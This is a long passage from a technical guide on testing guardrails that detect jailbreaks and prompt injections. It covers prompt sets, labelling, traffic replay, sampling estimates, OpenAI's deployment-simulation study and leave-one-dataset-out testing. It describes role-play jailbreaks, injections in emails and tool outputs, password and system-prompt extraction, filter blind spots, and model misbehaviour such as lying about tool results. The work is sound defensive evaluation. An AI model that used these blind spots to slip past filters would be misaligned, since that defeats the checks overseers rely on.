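A filter that blocked every mention of chemicals would catch many chemical-weapons attacks, but it would also block harmless chemistry questions. Tests on ordinary traffic would barely reveal this problem because few people ask about chemistry. For the 2025 filters, the measured rate of overblocking depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used. The filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, but blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related user queries that the model had not refused. On chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks, they wrongly flagged 1.5% in MMLU and 26% in GPQA, which has much harder questions.

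The public sets XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that filters and models tend to mistake for harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds using OR-Bench and real conversations from the public log WildChat. They accepted up to 5 percentage points of extra false positives on OR-Bench but only 0.5 on WildChat's longer conversations.

Such harmless prompts also help filters detect attacks. When Sharma and colleagues left out the training data generated from the "allowed" half of their policy, the filters became much less robust. A filter that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, and more attacks then score below that threshold.

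The harmless prompts should match the attacks in form as well as subject. WildJailbreak does this with four kinds of prompt:

| | Plain request | Written like a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Asks openly for something forbidden | Hides the same request in a role play |
| Harmless | Uses alarming words in an innocent question | Asks for a cake recipe in a similar role play |

If the bottom-right cell is empty, a filter can score well by blocking all role play.

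A developer can fill it by taking each attack, keeping its framing, length, language, encoding and channel, and replacing the request with one that the policy allows. For a prompt injection against the office assistant, the harmless partner might be an email with a legitimate instruction, such as a request to forward an invoice to accounts. Ordinary emails often contain instructions, so a detector that flags every instruction would be useless.

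Language models can write many of these prompts, but someone has to check them. Sharma and colleagues dropped one batch of generated attacks and harmless prompts from their later training data because the prompts meant to be harmless were too close to the forbidden categories.

Real users are another source of prompts. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, took 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer networks. The students needed help protecting their systems, but their requests often looked like an attacker's. Prompts like these avoid the artificial style of text written for a test, though they come from only one kind of user.

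### Labels

Annotators need written rules before they start. Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI have annotators give the request one score and then separately score how much the answer would help someone cause harm. Annotators score the request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The score depends on what the user actually asks for, so a cover story doesn't change it.

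This separation suits guardrail tests. An input filter receives only the prompt, so its test label should depend only on the prompt, while an attack success rate needs a label for the answer. Keeping both labels also shows which attacks never worked. When Sharma and colleagues re-ran a sample of prompts from their paid programme on a helpful-only model, only about 16% got a sufficiently detailed harmful answer, probably because many attackers had changed the question to get past the filters. A suite made from the raw attempts would therefore consist mostly of failed attacks.

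Automatic graders need checking as well. In the paid programme, some participants scored well by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. During the public demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% for one question.

With several annotators, a developer can measure how consistently they apply the rules. Fleiss' kappa is a common measure:

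κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the average share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose three people label 100 prompts. They all call 80 harmless and 5 harmful, and on the other 15 one person says harmful and two say harmless. On each disputed prompt, one of the three pairs of people agrees, so P = (85 + 15/3)/100 = 0.90. Only 10% of all the labels are "harmful", so Pₑ = 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 and kappa is just 0.44 despite the high agreement.

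The labels on those 15 prompts can change a guardrail's measured false-positive rate. Suppose a guardrail flags only those prompts and the 5 clear attacks. If the majority vote decides each label, its false-positive rate is 15/95, or about 16%. If one "harmful" vote is enough to label a prompt harmful, the rate is zero. The developer should clarify the policy to settle such cases, or report them separately.

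Published prompt sets rarely let readers check how reliable their labels are. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen sets of prompts asking for malicious code, including AdvBench and JailbreakBench. None reported an agreement statistic, such as Fleiss' kappa, for its labels of whether models had refused. They recommend using a panel of language models from different companies as judges, partly because a model may be biased when it judges answers from its own family. They also rightly want human labels for comparison, since five models can all make the same mistake.

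### Near-duplicates and records

Repeated attacks distort a guardrail's score. If 60 of 100 attacks are versions of one template, a guardrail that catches all 60 and half of the other 40 has a detection rate of 80%. Counting the template once lowers the rate to 21/41, or 51%.

Exact copies are easy to remove. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition computed a hash, a short code that depends on every character of the text, and deleted attacks with matching hashes for the same model and scenario. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so near-copies survive. To find those, the organisers compared embeddings and linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, which differed only slightly in wording and worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

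There is no standard threshold for "too similar", so it helps to read some pairs just above and below the chosen threshold. The program should compare only prompts with the same label, because a harmful prompt and its harmless partner are similar on purpose and it might otherwise delete one of them. Near-copies of an attack can stay in the suite as a group that counts once.

The developer should record each item's origin, age and success rate, which help to expose gaps in coverage. They should also record who wrote the item, which model it was aimed at, which seed and changes produced it, and who labelled it under which version of the policy. Cunningham and colleagues needed to know who wrote each exchange because they tested only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. The policy version matters because a change in the rules can make old labels wrong.

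The records should also cover who may read the items and how to withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous or private. None of the thirteen sets in Young and Moody's review had restricted access or a documented procedure for taking material down.

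## Replaying recorded traffic

In a replay, the developer runs recorded traffic through a new guardrail or model to see what it would have done. Recorded traffic contains attacks and harmless requests in their real proportions, unlike a suite of collected prompts. Replaying it gives good estimates of false positives and of the difference between two filters. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because attacks are rare and most of the log is unlabelled.

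### The procedure for a filter

Suppose a company wants to replace the input filter on its assistant. A replay could go like this:

1. Draw a random sample of recent requests, including the ones that the old filter blocked.
2. Remove names, account numbers and other identifying details. It is safer to put invented details in their place than to leave gaps, because a filter may score a text with gaps differently. A random code for each user lets the developer count 60 near-copies from one person as a group.
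3. Run the old and new filters on every request at the thresholds meant for real use, and store the scores as well as the decisions.
4. Have people label every request on which the filters disagree, without telling them which filter flagged it.
5. Have them also label the requests that both filters flagged, and a random sample of those that neither flagged.

Here are invented counts for 1,000,000 requests, before anyone has looked at the last row:

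| | Requests | Real attacks | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters flagged | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Only the old filter flagged | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Only the new filter flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Neither flagged | 997,200 | ? | ? |

The two rows of disagreements are enough to compare the filters on this traffic. The new filter catches 300 attacks that the old one misses and misses 200 that the old one catches, a net gain of 100. It also produces 300 more false alarms. The company has to decide whether catching each extra attack is worth three extra false alarms.

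The false-positive rates are also easy to work out. Almost all the traffic is harmless, so the new filter's rate is about 900 in 998,000, or 0.09%, almost regardless of what the last row contains. A few people could read and label all the flags, because a million requests would produce only 500 at the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured in its shadow run.

### Logs labelled only where the old filter fired

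A new filter cannot beat the old one's detection rate on a test set made up only of traffic the old filter flagged, however large the log. A developer may be drawn to such a set because it is already labeled, perhaps from staff reviews of each block. In the table, it corresponds to the first two rows, which contain 1,200 attacks. The old filter's detection rate on them is 100%, because any attack it missed is not in the set. The new filter flags 1,000 of them, or 83%, so it looks worse even though it caught more attacks in total (1,300 against 1,200).

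Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. People who test negative usually don't have a biopsy, which is invasive and expensive, so nobody knows how many of them are ill. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that such trials can't give a test's absolute sensitivity (its detection rate) but can give the ratio of two tests' sensitivities. Both filters' detection rates are divided by the same unknown total of attacks, so the total cancels out and the ratio is 1,300/1,200, or 1.08. This works only if the developer has labelled what either filter flagged.

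Calculating an absolute rate from the flagged requests alone requires an extra assumption, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out for pairs of medical tests in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*. The simplest assumption is that the two filters make their mistakes independently. The old filter caught 1,000 of the new filter's 1,300 attacks, so under this assumption it catches the same fraction of all attacks. Since it caught 1,200 attacks overall, the total would be 1,200 × 1,300/1,000 = 1,560, and both filters would have missed only 60. But two filters trained on similar data probably miss many of the same attacks, so the number missed by both could be far higher.

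### Estimating what both filters missed

The alternative is to label some of the 997,200 requests that neither filter flagged. Suppose the developer labels 2,000 at random and finds one attack. That implies about 997,200/2,000, or roughly 500, missed attacks in all. The filters' joint detection rate, the share of attacks that at least one of them flags, would be

1,500 / (1,500 + 500) = 75%.

But this estimate rests on a single attack, so the 95% range for the number of misses is wide, from about 13 to 2,800. (If there were fewer than 13 misses, a sample this size would have less than a 2.5% chance of containing any, and if there were more than 2,800, it would have less than a 2.5% chance of containing one or none.) Joint detection could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 99%, and the new filter's own detection rate from 30% to 86%. If there really are 500 misses, a sample of 2,000 would contain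 none of them about 37% of the time, and a careless developer would then report joint detection as 100%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) examine this problem for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, a paper about an EU law that makes platforms report how accurate their automatic moderation is. Their example is a simple keyword filter run on 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They wanted to estimate the share of toxic comments that remained to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence. For a plain random sample that takes about

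96 × (1 − p) / p

labels, where p is the share being estimated. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what the filter let through, so about 2,200 labels would do. In the replay example p is 0.05%, and the same precision would take about 190,000.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the labels. The developer groups the unflagged requests by how suspicious they look, for instance by the filters' scores, and takes a random sample from each group. The developer then estimates the number of misses in each group by multiplying the group's size by the share of attacks in its sample, and adds up these estimates to get the total.

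Suppose 450 of the 500 missed attacks are among the 10,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores, and the other 50 are scattered among the remaining 987,200. The developer still has 2,000 labels and uses 500 of them on the high-scoring group. That sample would contain about 22 attacks, and the 1,500 requests sampled from the rest would most likely contain none. This is good evidence of at least 260 misses, so joint detection is very unlikely to be above 85%. The bottom of the range is still about a third, because finding no attacks in 1,500 requests is consistent with up to 2,400 among the 987,200.

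More labels are needed to raise the bottom of the range:

| Sample | Attacks found | 95% range for misses | Joint detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 1 | 13 to 2,800 | 35% to 99% |
| 12,000 at random | 6 | 180 to 1,090 | 58% to 89% |
| 2,000 high-scoring, 10,000 from the rest | 90 and 0 | 350 to 930 | 62% to 81% |

The estimate is most precise when the developer gives each group labels in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the size of the group and p the share of attacks in it. In the example, the high-scoring group gets about 23% of the labels. Since nobody knows p beforehand, Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from every group and dividing up the remaining labels using the resulting estimates of p. Their best set-up needed about half as many labels as plain random sampling. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it,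 because people still supply the labels.

Social media companies routinely use such methods. For some kinds of violation, Meta uses stratified sampling to estimate how much of what people view breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest selects posts with a probability proportional to their views times a risk score. Pinterest then corrects for this in its estimate by giving more weight to posts that were unlikely to be chosen. Over a year of daily use, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

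Sampling can rely too much on the score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying by the risk score made the 95% range about 46% narrower, but multiplying by its fourth power made the range 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Pinterest also gives every post some chance of selection, including posts with no score yet. Guardrail developers should do the same, because attacks that every filter scores near zero are especially worth finding.

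A language model can label 10,000 requests cheaply, but when attacks are this rare even a very low error rate matters. Suppose it wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless requests as attacks. Across the whole log that adds about 1,000 imaginary misses to the 500 real ones, and the estimate of joint detection drops from 75% to 50%. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f),

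where r is the share of real violations that the labeller recognises and f is the share of harmless items that it labels wrongly. The developer has to estimate both from human labels, and f is hard to pin down when it is so small. For a sample of this size it is easier to have people check everything the model called an attack, which would be a few dozen requests at most in the low-scoring group. That gets rid of the false ones, but not of the attacks that the model failed to recognise. A labeller trained on much the same data as the filter may fail to recognise the very attacks that the filter missed.

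### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has used replay on a much larger scale, to test models rather than filters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took recent conversations with an earlier model, picked user messages at random, deleted everything after them, and had the new model write the next answer. A language model then checked each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool had returned. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic to measure the forecast's accuracy.

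The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for the latest model, GPT-5.4, are the strongest evidence because the team finalized them before looking at the outcomes. The team did this after the model's release, because they had improved the method in the meantime. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases retrospectively.

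OpenAI's usual test uses saved hard prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models in real use. Replay was much better than this test at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the saved prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the saved prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to them, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, replay's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, replay was right 20 times and the saved prompts 16 times.

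The forecasts of actual rates were usually fairly close. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. But replay did no better overall than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66):

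| Change in the real rate | Replay closer | "No change" closer |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 categories | 3 categories |
| Smaller | 3 categories | 6 categories |

Williams and colleagues reasonably stress the first row, because large changes matter most for release decisions, but a developer can't know beforehand which row a category will fall in. The team had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They disclosed the error, and correcting it turned replay's slight average advantage into a slight disadvantage.

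Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 answers. Replay predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207, so it correctly predicted a threefold increase. Replay was much less accurate for "calculator hacking", where a model does arithmetic with a browser tool but behaves as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

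To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own recorded conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between those answers and GPT-5.4's real behaviour must have come from the replay set-up. Any gap between its replayed answers to GPT-5.2's conversations and its replayed answers to its own must have come from a change in what people were asking. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

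Users' requests mattered less, but they did change. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations is probably better than drawing on several months of them, as they did.

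Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed answers would have found it before release. The test was retrospective and covered one fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence of how many rarer ones such a search would miss.

### Public logs as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from the public log WildChat, which people had with older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. When the WildChat conversations were used to predict which of two models would behave better, the prediction was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

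This is surprisingly good for such old material, but it has clear limits. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and that 3% contained only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour only if that behaviour occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations.

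Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how well WildChat works for filters. They set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The public log therefore gave a roughly correct, though high, estimate of the refusal rates, but it didn't reveal that one system would interrupt users almost twice as often as the other.

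### What carries over to filters

An input filter is easier to replay than a model because it only has to score recorded requests. The developer doesn't need to generate new text, which avoids much of what went wrong in OpenAI's forecasts. An output filter is also easy to replay if the target model stays the same, although there are no recorded answers to requests that the old input filter blocked. If the developer also changes the target model, it has to generate new answers and faces all the problems OpenAI had. Agents are harder still because the replay needs simulated tools.

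OpenAI's check on its own set-up is worth copying. Before trusting the new filter's results, the developer can run the old filter on the same log and compare its decisions with those it made at the time. The two sets of decisions should match almost perfectly. If they don't, the replay differs from the real service. For instance, it may cut long requests short or leave out earlier messages, or the removal of names may have changed the scores.

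It also makes sense to write down a forecast from the replay before release, for example that the new filter will flag 0.22% of requests, and to check it in a shadow run with the same labelling rules. If such forecasts are no better than assuming that the new filter will flag as much as the old one, the replay has added little to predicting the flag rate. Because OpenAI's rates moved so much from week to week, last month's traffic is probably a better guide than last year's.

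### What logs cannot contain

Replaying logged traffic favours the new filter, because the log contains only what people tried against the old one and nobody has yet searched for weaknesses in the new one. Some of the attacks in the log are there because they suited the old filter's blind spots, and a new filter with different blind spots will catch many of them. The log also can't show what a user would have typed next if a message the old filter allowed had been blocked.

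Recorded traffic also doesn't cover new features. OpenAI warns that past traffic may be a poor guide after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season. If the office assistant is about to start reading calendar invitations, the developer has no recorded invitations to replay and has to write those tests from the threat model.

A replay set may also omit some existing traffic. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, along with traffic from business customers and from programs that call the models directly. These omissions made little difference to their study of how ChatGPT answers its users, but they could be serious when testing a guardrail, because attached documents are one of the main channels for prompt injection. A replay without attachments might also show a low false-positive rate even if the filter blocks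 half of all ordinary contracts.

Very rare events usually escape a replay altogether. The chance that a sample of n requests contains at least one event with probability p is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of a million requests has about a 10% chance of including at least one event that occurs once in ten million requests. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 30 million. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would average ten such events daily, which is far too many if each one is a serious leak or a usable recipe for a weapon. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages and relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for anything rarer. Williams and colleagues suggest that stratified sampling could extend the limit, but this would work only for events that some model already scores as suspicious. An attack that every available model scores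 low would stay among the 987,200 low-scoring requests, and labeling even 10,000 of those would probably miss it.

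## Splitting the data so that overfitting shows

A developer who trains a guardrail has to hold back some labelled examples to test it on, and the choice of examples can determine whether overfitting shows.

### Why a random split flatters a filter

The usual approach is to shuffle all the examples together and set aside a fifth for testing. In cross-validation, the developer cuts the shuffled examples into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Both methods work well if future inputs will resemble the examples. But a collection of attacks and harmless prompts often comes from a dozen or more separate datasets, and shuffling puts prompts from every dataset on both sides of the split. A filter can then get a high score by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

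A filter can easily score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. One dataset, Mosscap, records people's attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. All of its roughly 10,000 prompts count as attacks, and each comes after the same instruction telling the chatbot to keep the password secret. A filter that flags this instruction labels the whole dataset correctly, whatever the users typed. It would also flag a harmless question to the same chatbot, but the dataset contains no such questions. After merging one small dataset into Mosscap, Fomin had 17 datasets, of which six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts. In those eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset also gives the label.

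Near-copies add to the problem. Suppose the collection includes 60 versions of one jailbreak template. A random 80/20 split puts about 48 of them in the training data and 12 in the test, and the chance that all 60 land on the same side is less than one in 600,000. A filter that has memorised the template gets those 12 right without having to generalise. To avoid this, *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which tests a filter for agents' tool calls, sorts related prompts into "lineage groups" and splits the data by group. A developer who grouped near-copies while cleaning the suite can reuse those groups. Even then, the training and test prompts still come from the same sources.

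In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy can depend on training and test prompts coming from the same source. They trained probes on pairs of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on other prompts from the same two datasets. But when they tested probes for seven target models on AdvBench and HarmBench, which the probes had not seen, the detection rate was between 0% and 43%.

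The worst results, all below 16%, came from probes trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions. These probes had probably learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as safe, which would explain why they did badly on AdvBench and HarmBench, where most prompts are instructions.

A further experiment indicates that the probes had mostly learned how the harmful datasets were phrased. The team had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in several datasets while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes let 83% to 100% of them pass.

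Running a very simple filter on a test can show whether the test is too easy. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on their random splits. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained a similar filter on single words from 18 datasets. On new prompts from the same datasets, its area under the ROC curve was 0.99 and its detection rate was 61.8%. On nine other datasets, the detection rate fell to 39.6%. If a word counter does well on a test, a more sophisticated filter's high score on that test is weak evidence that it has learned more than word patterns.

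More capable filters can generalize better. In the same study, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa caught 96.3% of attacks from familiar datasets and 91.0% from unfamiliar ones. But the published figures imply that its false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains a filter on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out, then repeats this for each dataset in turn. For the i-th dataset, Dᵢ, the result is

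LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the filter trained on everything except Dᵢ, and M is whatever measure the developer has chosen, such as accuracy. On a dataset of attacks only, accuracy is just the detection rate, and on a dataset of harmless prompts only, it is one minus the false-positive rate. The threshold should also come from the other datasets, because setting it on Dᵢ would give the filter information about the test.

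The area under the ROC curve needs both attacks and harmless prompts, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets to calculate it. The filters were probes on four target models:

| Target model | Area in cross-validation | Area with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

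Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, the Llama probe ranks 88 the wrong way round, up from 4. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets did not reveal this. The probe's area under the curve on them was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data.

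The gap varied widely between datasets. These are the Llama probe's accuracies on the six that have official test sets:

| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
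| Deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron is a collection of real office emails, all of them harmless, so any email the probe flags is a false positive. Its row shows the false-positive rate rising from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe is trained without Enron. A company would soon switch off a guardrail that blocked one in six harmless emails. Most of the other emails in Fomin's collection contain injected instructions, so without Enron the probe probably learned to associate emails with attacks.

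Failures are hard to predict from the type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when it had not trained on them. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The developer should therefore look at the result for every dataset, not just the average.

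On the five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower with the source left out, so the gap does not come only from datasets with a single label. But pooling may exaggerate the drop in the area under the curve, because the pooled scores come from 17 separately trained probes, and a 0.6 from one may not be equivalent to a 0.6 from another. In ordinary cross-validation the five probes are nearly identical, so this hardly matters.

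### When the method is too harsh or too lenient

Leaving a dataset out of training can make the test unfairly hard. Without Enron, the probe had very few examples of ordinary emails, whereas a developer building a guardrail for email would collect some. The 17.4% shows what can happen when the training data lacks a common kind of harmless text. A filter trained on other companies' emails might do much better.

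Leaving out one dataset at a time can also be too easy a test, because datasets are often related. The Llama probe caught 71.1% of harmful requests when Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench separately, but only 44.6% with both left out. A developer who also uses sets derived from these two should leave out the whole family. Some of Fomin's supposedly unseen test items were also in the training data, because 10.5% of the texts in the collection, all of them harmless prompts, had an exact copy in another dataset. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap.

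With 17 datasets, the developer also has to train 17 filters, which takes minutes for a simple probe but could be impractical for a large language model trained on a million examples. Setting aside a few distinctive datasets once, as Zizzo and colleagues did, is a compromise that requires less training.

A good result on the held-out attacks doesn't show that a filter can resist an attacker who adapts to it, because those attacks are also fixed.

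### Looking for shortcuts

Training another classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from can show whether a filter could be using the source as a shortcut. Fomin's classifier was right 89.1% of the time when it used the same activations as the Llama probe. It reached 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in which each number ideally stands for one recognisable idea. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time. The activations therefore contained readily usable information about the source, although this alone does not show that the filter used it.

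To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin trained a filter on the autoencoder's features and compared their weights with and without each dataset. The "retention" of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ,₋ᵢ / wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the filter trained on all the data, wⱼ,₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is missing, and the minimum is over all the datasets. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full filter. Leaving out most datasets changes it very little, but without one of them it drops to 0.1. Its retention is then 0.05, so it owes nearly all its weight to that dataset. A negative retention means that the feature counts as evidence of an attack in one filter and of harmlessness in the other.

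Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for each model, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama figure rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts would have been hard to spot without measuring retention, because they were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts and so looked like genuine signs of harm.

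A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains injections in tool outputs, a feature that correctly recognises them will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out. Fomin also does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, since removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them.

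Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last one below on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train the filter so that a second classifier cannot identify the source | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
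| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of them helped much. The second remedy is the most informative. Removing the directions that identify the source raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of injected emails, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference (−0.02 points). The directions that identify the source must therefore also carry some information about harm. Fomin didn't tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

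Adding more sources to the training data seems more promising. Fomin's Llama probe, which could learn from the other 16 datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained on two datasets caught at most 43% of AdvBench and 31% of HarmBench. The two studies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) combines leave-one-dataset-out testing with nine other checks on a detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks. One check shuffles the labels and retrains the detector. Its performance should then drop to chance, and if it doesn't, information about the test labels is leaking into the training. Another check measures whether the detector's score rises or falls with prompt length, because jailbreaks are often much longer than ordinary questions and a filter can easily learn to flag long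 prompts.

### Choosing what to leave out

Some filters do extremely well on material left out of their training, but these results depend on what the training and test data still have in common.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a filter against prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. The test left one of four families of attack out of training at a time. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false positives. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so a filter that had only learned to recognise that pool, and flagged everything else, could have got the same result. AdvGuard may well be better than that, but this test can't rule out the simpler explanation.

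The test of the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) has the opposite limitation. It used emails, Wikipedia articles and web pages from collections that the detector had not seen, and the area under the curve stayed at 0.9996 or higher. But every malicious document had an injection placed in the middle. The result is good evidence that the detector doesn't rely on quirks of the Enron emails it trained on, but weak evidence that it would catch injections built in other ways. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also reports error rates close to zero on unfamiliar subjects, such as messaging and social media, after training on others, such as coding and shopping. All eight subjects come from one benchmark, though, which the detector's developers built.

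| What the developer leaves out | What the training and test data still share |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | Sources, attack methods, subjects and often near-copies |
| Groups of near-copies | Sources, attack methods and subjects |
| Subjects or host documents | Attack methods, and often the people or program that wrote the attacks |
| Families of attack | Harmless prompts |
| Whole datasets | Anything that related datasets have in common |

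It is therefore best to leave out attacks and harmless material together. For the office assistant, the developer could train without one public set of injections and without any emails from the legal department, then test on both. If the score drops, they can put one back into the training data to find out which one caused the drop.

Another option is to change just one thing in the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses two sets of tool outputs from AgentDojo, one with three types of injection and the other with five different types. The surrounding material is of the same kind in both sets, so if a detector does well on one and badly on the other, the difference is probably due to the injections.

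### New prompts for a finished guardrail

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the filter. A company that buys a finished guardrail usually can't do that, and often doesn't know what the training data contained, but it can still test the guardrail on several different sources. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three publicly released prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. With those thresholds fixed, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. By contrast, such detectors are close to perfect in their developers' own tests, according to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026).

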